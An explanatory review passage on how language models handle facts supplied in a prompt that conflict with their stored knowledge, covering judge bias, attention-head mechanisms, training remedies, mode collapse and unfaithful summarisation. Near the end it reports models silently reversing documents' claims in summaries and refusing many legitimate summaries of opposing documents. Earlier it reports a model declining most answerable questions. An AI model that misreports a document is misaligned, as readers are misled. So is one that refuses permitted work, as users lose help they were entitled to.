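Sun and colleagues found signs of this in a small check of 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between two people but 0.79 between people and GPT-4o. In one case, a passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended remedies such as motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the expected answer was simply "yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice,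 and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the remedies were dangerous.

In the Czech and Slovak study, the measured penalty for counterfactual data depended on which model judged the outputs. Kochelka and colleagues tested nine open models in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language related to Czech with about 25,000 speakers. Each model produced 11,388 outputs. The small penalty of 0.049 points on the five-point scale comes from their main judge, Kimi K3. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large.

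Kochelka and colleagues had good reason to trust Kimi K3 more than DeepSeek as a judge. They scored 540 outputs by hand to refine the judge's instructions, then scored another 108 to test it. They measured agreement with the human scores using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both samples, while DeepSeek fell from 0.56 to 0.35.

But even the better judge, Kimi K3, had a bias larger than the effect it was measuring. On the hand-scored outputs, it gave higher scores than the human scorers did, by 0.35 points for true records and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The 0.19-point difference is about four times the measured penalty. This difference can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the hand-scored sample deliberately included many poor outputs, but it is large enough to leave unclear whether counterfactual data reduced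 faithfulness at all.

DeepSeek's larger penalty may not come from recognising false facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked it to classify the sentences, it labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual, so the cause of its bias is unclear. The bias would also have been hard to see in its overall record, since 81% of its scores on the first sample were within one point of the human score. To detect such a bias, researchers need to compare the judge's errors on true inputs with its errors on false ones.

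Some of the penalty probably has nothing to do with knowledge conflict. Records with invented names, which could not contradict anything the models knew, lost 0.030 points, leaving about 0.019 for the contradiction itself. Telling the models to treat the records as authoritative and not to correct them barely changed the scores.

The average may also be small because the facts were local and the models often did not know them. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the records into true, counterfactual and invented, even the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Many of the counterfactual records therefore may not have contradicted anything the models knew.

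An average can also hide rare but complete failures. If 1.2% of outputs fell from a score of 5 to a score of 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only about 0.05. The sentence that restored the year 1620 could be one of a few such serious overrides.

### What sets the rate

Plausibility, popularity, prior commitment and task wording all change the rate, but the effect of one can depend on another. In *Three Regimes*, models told to use only the document nearly always complied, so the subject's popularity had no effect. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick adopted 56% of the false answers about obscure subjects and 27% of those about popular ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12% and zero.

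The effect of plausibility similarly depends on the task. Sun and colleagues found that a passage's plausibility made a large difference when models were supposed to answer from memory, but that models showed no strong preference for plausible passages when they were supposed to use the passage. A clear instruction about which source to use can therefore outweigh the other factors, at least when the supplied fact is short and the answer is easy to find.

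These results suggest that a user who states an unusual fact once and asks a simple question about it will usually get an answer that uses the fact. The model is more likely to reject the fact if it contradicts an answer the model has already given about a famous subject. For longer outputs, the reported rejection rate also depends on the judge. In the Czech and Slovak study, the two judges' measured penalties differed by 0.128 points, more than twice the penalty the better judge found.

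## What happens inside the model, and can it be changed?

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of many similar layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers in two steps. First, each attention head weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and copies over a mixture of information from their lists. Then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Much of the model's parametric knowledge appears to be stored in the feed-forward weights.

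If xₗ is a token's list after layer l, aₗ is what the attention heads add and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds, then

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ.

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. The relative probability of the two answers depends only on the difference between their scores:

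P(Rome) / P(Paris) = exp(score for Rome − score for Paris).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that copying from the prompt adds 3.0 to the score for Rome, recall from the weights adds 2.5 to the score for Paris, and nothing else separates them. Rome is then about 1.6 times as probable as Paris. If the copying were a fifth weaker, it would add only 2.4 and Paris would become more probable, so a modest change inside the network can reverse the answer.

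### Following a false capital through the network

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced conflicts of this kind in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They set the output of individual parts to zero, or blocked attention between particular tokens, and measured how this changed the answer's probability.

In the early layers, the feed-forward parts seem to add related information to words such as "France". Attention in the middle layers then carries the content of the question to the last token. The conflict arises in the later layers, where attention heads bring in the candidate answers. "Rome" comes from the word "Rome" in the prompt, while "Paris" comes partly from the word "France", even where it appears in the false sentence. When the model gave the true capital, blocking attention to the false capital made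 the true capital more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the true capital less probable.

The timing seems to hold for newer models. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) ran similar prompts on 31 models from four families and applied the network's final scoring step to the intermediate layers. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

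A model can also favor the supplied answer at an intermediate layer and still output a different one. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "Google", the answer in the prompt, is the most probable word at layer 26, but the model outputs "Apple". On a collection of counterfactual statements, Llama 2 7B gave the answer in the context 54.3% of the time. Reading the answer from the best intermediate layer raised this to 70.8%, and multiplying an intermediate layer's output by five raised it to 75.0%. In many of the failures, then, the model had already extracted the supplied fact, and later layers displaced it.

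### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues found that some later attention heads mainly raised the probability of the stored answer, and others that of the supplied answer. They called these memory heads and context heads. To measure one head's contribution, they ran the prompt normally, ran it again with the false capital replaced by a placeholder, and then repeated the normal run with only that head's output taken from the placeholder run.

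Removing a small share of the heads changed many of the answers. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against the context raised use of the supplied capital from 50.3% to 88.8% on average. Removing heads that worked against memory raised use of the stored capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. The heads were found with questions about capitals, but removing them also affected answers about official languages, countries and continents.

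 The effect therefore did not depend on one kind of fact.

In some cases, instructions were much less effective than removing attention heads. When the false capital appeared in a longer document, Llama 2 7B used it only 4.0% of the time, and 2.2% with a prompt asking it to rely on the document. Removing heads raised the figure to 73.4%. Jin and colleagues did not test how this affected the models' other abilities, and they note that the same heads may serve other functions.

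Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division into two kinds of head does not hold when the prompt changes. They tested Google's small model Gemma 2B with a single false sentence and with a fluent false passage. For the single sentence, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the supplied answer, which would make them memory heads. For the passage, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

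Removing too many helpful heads together could also undo some of the gain. With a false passage in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes what later heads receive, so a head that favoured the context in the intact network may behave differently once other heads are removed.

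Li, Chen and Tong call this mixing of roles superposition, and they show in a simplified two-layer network how ordinary training can produce it. One head learns both to copy a word from earlier in the text and to retrieve a stored fact. If C₁ and C₂ are the strengths with which it attends to the copied word and to the subject of the fact, and C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it outputs the two answers, the network gives the stored answer when

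exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃.

Neither task causes trouble during training, because each example calls for only one of them. The conflict appears when a prompt triggers both.

### Just Run Twice

Their remedy, Just Run Twice, works without retraining the model:

1. Take a handful of example prompts (four in the main experiments), covering prompts with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false passage.
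2. Strengthen or weaken each head in turn and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer. Discard any head that makes matters worse in any of the three conditions, and keep a few of the best, such as five.
3. Run the model on the new prompt without changing anything, and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a multiple of each saved output at the place it came from. A positive multiple strengthens the head's original contribution, and a negative one cancels it.

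The second run uses the contributions that the heads made in the unmodified network, so early changes cannot distort later corrections. The table shows Gemma's average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the goal was to ignore the false context.

| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
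| Removing heads | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Same idea with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Just Run Twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The method can also make a model follow the context more closely. On five tests where the correct answer depends on following the context, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 51.1% for context-aware decoding, which amplifies the context's effect on the output probabilities. On proverbs with a changed ending, a task that larger models failed in the Inverse Scaling Prize, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 74.6%.

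*Where Knowledge Collides*, a study of contradictions within a model's own stored knowledge, also got results from Just Run Twice with only a small subset of attention heads.

 *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced those contradictions to the final few layers of all four models it tested.

The method runs the network twice, which roughly doubles the computation, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems lack. Someone also has to choose in advance whether to favour the context or the model's memory. The method carries out that choice but does not help decide which source is right.

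### Lost copies and late recall

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers longer than the one-word answers about capitals. Llama 2 7B wrote these longer answers from accurate documents, but some contained claims that the documents contradicted or did not support. The researchers focused on copying heads, which are attention heads whose weights tend to pass a token's content on unchanged. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) also attributes the transfer of information from input to output to a special set of heads.

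Part of the evidence is correlational. *ReDeEP* measured how similar the text each attention head attended to was to the token the model then wrote. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, this similarity was higher in faithful answers, and the heads most closely linked to errors were often copying heads. The late feed-forward layers changed the predicted words more in unfaithful answers. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text, but that the information was lost before it reached the output.

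The researchers then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability of faithful answers significantly more than the same changes elsewhere. This shows these parts matter for faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence that any particular error happened because a copied fact faded. Many of the errors were also unsupported additions rather than replacements of a supplied fact.

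The two accounts also differ on where stored facts enter. In GPT-2 XL, removing the late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on the answer, whereas *ReDeEP* attributes the influence of stored facts to those layers. The models, tasks and interventions all differ, and zeroing a layer is not the reverse of amplifying it.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), a Brown University study, provides stronger causal evidence and suggests that adding up separate contributions is too simple an account. The researchers tested models that accept both text and images, using only facts each model could recall and things it could recognise. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then ask about the tower by name or with a photograph. Gemma 3 12B gave the country it had stored, instead of the one in the prompt, for 2.2% of the named buildings and 83.0%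 of the pictured ones. The gap varied widely between models and questions, and was almost absent in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

When the researchers stopped a name's tokens from attending to the false statement, stored answers became much more likely. Restoring the feed-forward layers' normal outputs largely removed this increase. Attention to the context had therefore been suppressing recall as well as adding a rival answer. Blocking the same attention made little difference for photographs.

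This is probably because the network takes more layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then recall has already begun. To test this, Paraselli and colleagues copied the picture's representation from a late layer into the first one. The model then gave stored answers almost as rarely as when the subject was named. A user's correction may therefore fail because the network connects it to the right subject too late.

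### Prompts that attribute the claim

The simplest remedy is to reword the prompt. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented a passage as something said by someone named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The question is then about what Bob said, which the model cannot answer from stored facts.

An OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation answered questions about passages with swapped names. The test used only questions the model could answer from memory. The memorisation ratio, as defined by Longpre and colleagues, was 35.2% with a plain prompt and 11.0% when the prompt attributed the passage to Bob. Adding an instruction to read the passage lowered it to 9.1%.

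Worked examples in the prompt helped more, but only if they were counterfactual. With ordinary examples and the plain question, the ratio rose to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can get such examples right from memory. It fell to 7.0% with counterfactual examples, and to 3.0% with all the measures combined. On a task about identifying relationships between people and organisations, the combined measures only roughly halved the ratio, from 22.5% to 11.6%.

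Wording still matters in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course". A prompt that works for one model therefore needs testing on another.

Instructions to trust the context can also make models less accurate when the context is correct. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on 959 questions with correct context. With an instruction to stay faithful to the context, the share of correct answers fell from 98.68% to 91.26%. The instruction also included rules for when to abstain, so it is unclear which part caused the drop.

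### Training with contrasting documents

General training after pretraining does not reliably fix the problem. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, it made Qwen3 models give the stored answer 12.7 points less often on average, but made the instruction-trained Ministral 3 models give it 20.9 points more often.

Training can improve accuracy while making overrides more common. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes an answer, a larger teacher model provides its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The questions were about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers also made a version of the paper with one crucial fact changed, so that it supported a different answer.

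The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The last column shows how often the model repeated its answer after the paper had changed, counting only questions it had answered correctly from the original paper.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
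| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Teacher shown the crucial passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

On ordinary papers, the student's prior often matches the paper's answer, so training can reward a student that barely uses the paper. Distillation did the most damage where the student already preferred the original answer without seeing the paper. In those cases, it made the student keep that answer about 20 points more often, compared with 5 points where the preference was weakest.

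Xu and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question. Let s(a | D) be the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer a after reading document D. If D supports a and its partner supports b, the added penalty is

max(0, 0.2 − s(a | D) + s(b | D)).

The penalty disappears once the supported answer leads by at least 0.2. The same rule applies to the partner document with the answers reversed, so a fixed preference for one answer cannot satisfy both. Training with this penalty recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on altered papers, but the student still kept the old answer more often than before distillation. Showing the teacher the crucial passage worked better, though someone has to mark that passage in the training data.

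*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained without such pairs. Simple questions always came with enough context to answer them, while questions that combined several facts never did. The model then declined to answer 95.6% of the combined questions even when the context was sufficient, apparently because it had learned to go by the type of question instead of checking the context. When every question appeared in training with both sufficient and insufficient context, this fell to 10.6%.

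### Preference training and its cost

Preference training can use the same contrast. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text containing all of them and nothing else. To build training pairs, they deleted some claims from a list and had a model write a second text from what remained. Which text is better depends on the context, with the original preferred for the full list and the second for the shortened list.

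Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score from 69.1% to 91.0%. F1 combines the share of output claims that the input supports with the share of input claims that the output includes. The tests included biographies with swapped identities, such as one describing Oscar Wilde as a pioneer of quantum mechanics, but the score also counts ordinary omissions and additions, so it does not measure overrides alone.

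*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) pursues faithfulness more aggressively, using DPO to favour answers that copy heavily from the context. The goal is a model that relies on the context even when it is counterfactual. This suits a puzzle or a story, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat an error in a medical document. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that following altered documents is not a general measure of trustworthiness.

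The reverse training has a cost too. The fine-tuning by Li, Li and colleagues gained Qwen3-8B 49 points against false claims but lost it 27 points on valid corrections. If w is the share of disagreements in which the user is wrong, the training helps overall only when

49w > 27(1 − w),

which means that w must exceed about 36%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could in principle keep it from always favoring either its stored knowledge or the information supplied to it. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses it to teach a model to combine the two when they conflict. However, the study does not establish how the model responds as the evidence changes, for example when four of five retrieved passages are wrong instead of one. A single statement from a user is even harder to judge, because there are no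 other passages to compare it with.

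## Does preference training push answers toward the typical?

Preference training can teach a model to follow its context if the preferred answers do so, as with the claim lists that He and colleagues used. But most preference data are collected for broader purposes, and they may also teach a model to produce whatever readers find familiar. This may lead to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few typical ones even though many others would be acceptable.

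Mode collapse and override differ in what the user asked for. "Write a story" is an open request, so a story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias satisfies it, and the problem shows only when thousands of stories have the same keeper. A request for a keeper named Micheal is closed on that point, so a single story that calls him Michael is enough to show that the model didn't follow it.

### From image generators to stories

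The term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN consists of two networks, one that produces images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. The first can succeed by producing a few convincing kinds of image over and over, which leaves out most of the variety in the training data. (A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.)

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, applied the term "mode collapse" to language models. The study collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that described an author's education, ethnicity, gender and other traits. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the most repetitive stories and often reused names such as Amara and Rachel, whatever author the prompt described. This comes close to overriding the user's input, because the prompt asked for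 a particular kind of author.

Another borderline case is a request for a random choice. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, and repeated each of 200 tasks 50 times. A model that makes the same choice every time is not following the instruction, even though any single choice is acceptable. On a scale from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (all options equally often), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 on the English text tasks and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.78. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they could not first work out a way of randomising in writing.

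### Why raters might favour the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who compare outputs for preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If two answers are equally good, raters may therefore prefer the more typical one, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They write the reward for response y to prompt x as

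r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x),

where u is the response's real usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

Preference training by reinforcement learning usually looks for the new probabilities p that maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))],

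with the average taken over the new model's responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its strength. Apart from a constant, this expression equals −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between p and a distribution proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). The mismatch is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is

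p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Putting in the biased reward gives

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x, y)/β).

The last factor is the same for equally useful responses, so their probabilities are proportional to the original probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than one whenever α is positive, which shifts probability toward responses that were already likely. DPO has the same optimum, so the argument applies to it too.

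To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness and checked whether the more probable response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Each standard deviation increase in typicality multiplied the odds of a response being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That check did not hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 rather than people had labelled one of the datasets.

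These estimates don't apply directly to the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token one. The data therefore support a bias toward typical text but don't show that it is strong enough to explain collapse in whole stories. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and some of the more probable ones may be better written.

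### From a leaning to a rule

The same exponent could make overrides more consistent. Suppose that, after reading the prompt, a model gives the usual value a probability of 60% and the stated value 40%, and that raters consider both equally good. Raising these to the third power gives

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 0.77,

so the usual value rises to 77% and the stated value falls to 23%. If the stated value had started at 60%, it would have risen to 77% instead. Sharpening turns a leaning into a rule, but it does not create the leaning.

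Low-temperature sampling does the same without any training. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's scores before the program converts them into probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature. In the example, a temperature of one third also gives 77%. (Strong guidance in image generators also reduces variety, though it does so by amplifying the prompt's effect.)

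Preference training probably does more to reduce variety than sharpen the model's distribution by raising its probabilities to a power, since a higher temperature should largely undo that. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), which asked people to judge how similar stories were, found that changing the temperature did little to make them more varied. However, the temperatures that still produce readable text may be too low to cancel a large exponent.

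The assumption that raters consider both values equally good will often be wrong, because a rater who checks the output against the prompt should prefer the stated value. After cubing, the odds favour the usual value by 3.375 to 1, so the stated value becomes the more likely output if its advantage in usefulness is more than about 1.22β. When β is small, even a slight preference for accuracy is enough. Sharpening is therefore most likely to cause overrides that raters overlook, such as one changed letter in a name.

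The example also depends on defining "typical" as probable given the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do. Raters might instead favour what is familiar in general, regardless of the prompt. Preference training could then create a leaning against an unusual fact as well as strengthen an existing leaning. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether raters have this broader preference.

### Where the variety goes

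Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3 70B, an open model, after each stage of training. On their scale, where 100% is the most varied, the pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and to 10.8% after DPO. DPO roughly halved the score, but fine-tuning had lowered it more.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of another open model, Olmo 3 7B, across 15 tasks. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

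| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, which probably explains why it lost variety early. It had little variety left when DPO began. Instruct learned from a broader mix and lost much more during DPO. Preference data therefore cannot be the only cause of collapse, and in Think they were a minor one.

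Not all of the lost variety is harmful either, since answers vary less when a model stops giving wrong ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, both versions lost about 63% of their variety, yet a judging model chose their stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

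A study from September 2026 shows that collapse is not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers from a model coincide with how often two answers from people do:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match.

A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers vary more than people's. Before further training, three of four small models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where answers were compared by similarity rather than exact matching, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

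However, a model could produce the right amount of variety and still be unfaithful to what a user tells it. It could name 1% of its characters "Micheal", matching the population in the earlier spelling example, and still change the spelling when a user's name is Micheal.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is a prompt that asks for five responses, each with a probability. It can also ask that every probability be below 0.10. They reason that a collapsed model asked for one joke will give the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes will give a typical distribution, which contains many. When they asked for US states this way, the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. Models asked for one state at a time kept naming a few, such as California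 and Texas.

In creative writing, the prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. It also kept the variety of Tulu 3's poems at about 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for a direct request. But the prompt uses more computation, and less capable models sometimes write worse when they follow it.

In Verbalized Sampling, asking for probabilities may add little variety. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list of five, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The ratings for poems were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seem to have mattered more for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

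If a collapsed model almost always gives the usual value instead of the one the user supplied, asking for several answers may make the supplied value appear again. But at best, this method restores the original 60% and 40% split, and the user wanted the supplied value every time.

### Names in fiction

Current models' stories have narrowed toward the same few names and details. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse".

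These words are not especially common in human writing. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. In the data used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining, only about 4% of stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the data for fine-tuning on examples to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

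Sharpening could still explain part of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Elias" a probability of 3% and 97 other names 1% each. If sharpening cubes these probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, "Elias" rises to 27 / (27 + 97), or about 22%. Sharpening doesn't explain why the model slightly favoured the name to begin with, and neither does the name's frequency in novels. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appeared in many of the other stories, but they did not test this.

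Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model's favourite name accounted for 21–23% of its named characters, with or without a general instruction to avoid clichéd names. The favourites were mostly not the most popular names in real life. The top five generated names and the top five registered names overlapped only in French. "Léo" led both French lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. A model's typical output can therefore differ greatly from what is typical of people.

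The researchers then banned each model's 20 favourite names. The chance that two characters shared one of the old favourites fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but new favourites appeared. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare this to squeezing a balloon, though the ban still reduced repetition by roughly three quarters. After the ban, the share of English names found in a register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

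A version of Verbalized Sampling worked better. The model wrote each story with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set at random. This reduced repetition by 89%. Adding a penalty for names that the model had already used many times increased the reduction to 95%.

The ban on certain names also bears on the link between collapse and override. The models mostly obeyed it, even though their free choices remained narrow. A collapsed model can therefore still follow a closed request, at least when the prompt states it as plainly as a list of forbidden words.

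### Collapse and override in the same models

*Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a joint test. It examined three model families for both variety and in-context steerability, its term for the ability to use new information in the prompt to move away from a prior. One task was to predict a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The versions trained to follow instructions were significantly less accurate than the pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. The same training rarely hurt performance on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill.

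Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction training may create priors too strong for examples in the prompt to overcome. This fits the sharpening account, but their tasks required a model to infer a pattern from examples, not to keep one stated fact. They also compared only the pretrained and finished versions, so their results can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages.

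The connection is looser for Tulu 3 70B. Zahraei and colleagues found that its summaries became less faithful to opposing documents after DPO, and a separate study found that its poems became less varied at the same stage. The studies used different tasks, and DPO could have caused both changes without one causing the other.

None of these studies measures both mode collapse and the override of single supplied facts in the same models, so the link between them is an inference. Researchers could test the sharpening account by recording the probabilities of the stated and usual values before and after DPO, for many prompts. If DPO only sharpens, the stated value should gain probability wherever it was already ahead and lose it wherever it was behind. If the usual value gains even where it was behind, preference training is also creating the tendency toward usual values.

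## Do models rewrite documents they disagree with?

If preference training biases models against unlikely claims, they should report such claims less faithfully after DPO than before. In October 2026, Zahraei and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published the most direct test of this. They asked models for one-sentence summaries of the documents in their 940 matched pairs. The documents average 264 words each. In one pair, one document reports that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other reports that the Sun orbits the Earth.

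The claims fall into three groups:

- Sensitive claims (386 pairs) include health misinformation, pseudoscience and social stereotypes.
- Harmless claims (248 pairs) concern plain facts and mathematics, such as a wrong value for an integral.
- Contested claims (306 pairs) concern open questions, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness. Here the models should have no firm belief, so these pairs serve as a control.

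The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Nineteen came from the open families Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Another language model sorted the summaries into the eight types. On all 100 summaries checked, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators about whether the summary was faithful.

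Every checkpoint was less faithful to the opposing documents than to the confirming ones. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points, in a Tulu 3 checkpoint trained without safety data, to 32.3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 30.7 points for sensitive claims, 16.8 for harmless ones and −0.4 for contested ones. The researchers call the effect "alignment-induced unfaithfulness", but safety rules don't cover harmless errors such as a wrong integral. Part of the gap must therefore come from ordinary conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge.

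The statements in the stereotype pairs also differ in more than whether they are true. One pair contrasts a statement that race does not determine character with an insult aimed at Black people. A model might avoid the insult because it is offensive, regardless of whether it has learned that the insult is false, so the gap on sensitive claims does not distinguish disbelief from avoidance.

### Similar gaps, different failures

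The gap counts every kind of failure equally. The table shows how much this hides, using results for summaries written without prior reasoning.

| Model | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | Gap (points) | Sensitive claims silently reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 14.5% |
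| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 1.3% |

In a silent reversal, a model reports the opposite of a document's claim as if the document had made it, which misleads readers who rely on the summary. For example, when a document claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found "no evidence" of such harm.

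Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never rewrote documents it disagreed with. On sensitive subjects, it refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents, and these refusals made up about four fifths of its failures there. On harmless claims, it more often summarised the document and then added a correction. Refusals and corrections may be unhelpful, but the user can see them. Tulu 3 70B had nearly the same gap, but its typical failure was one the user could not see.

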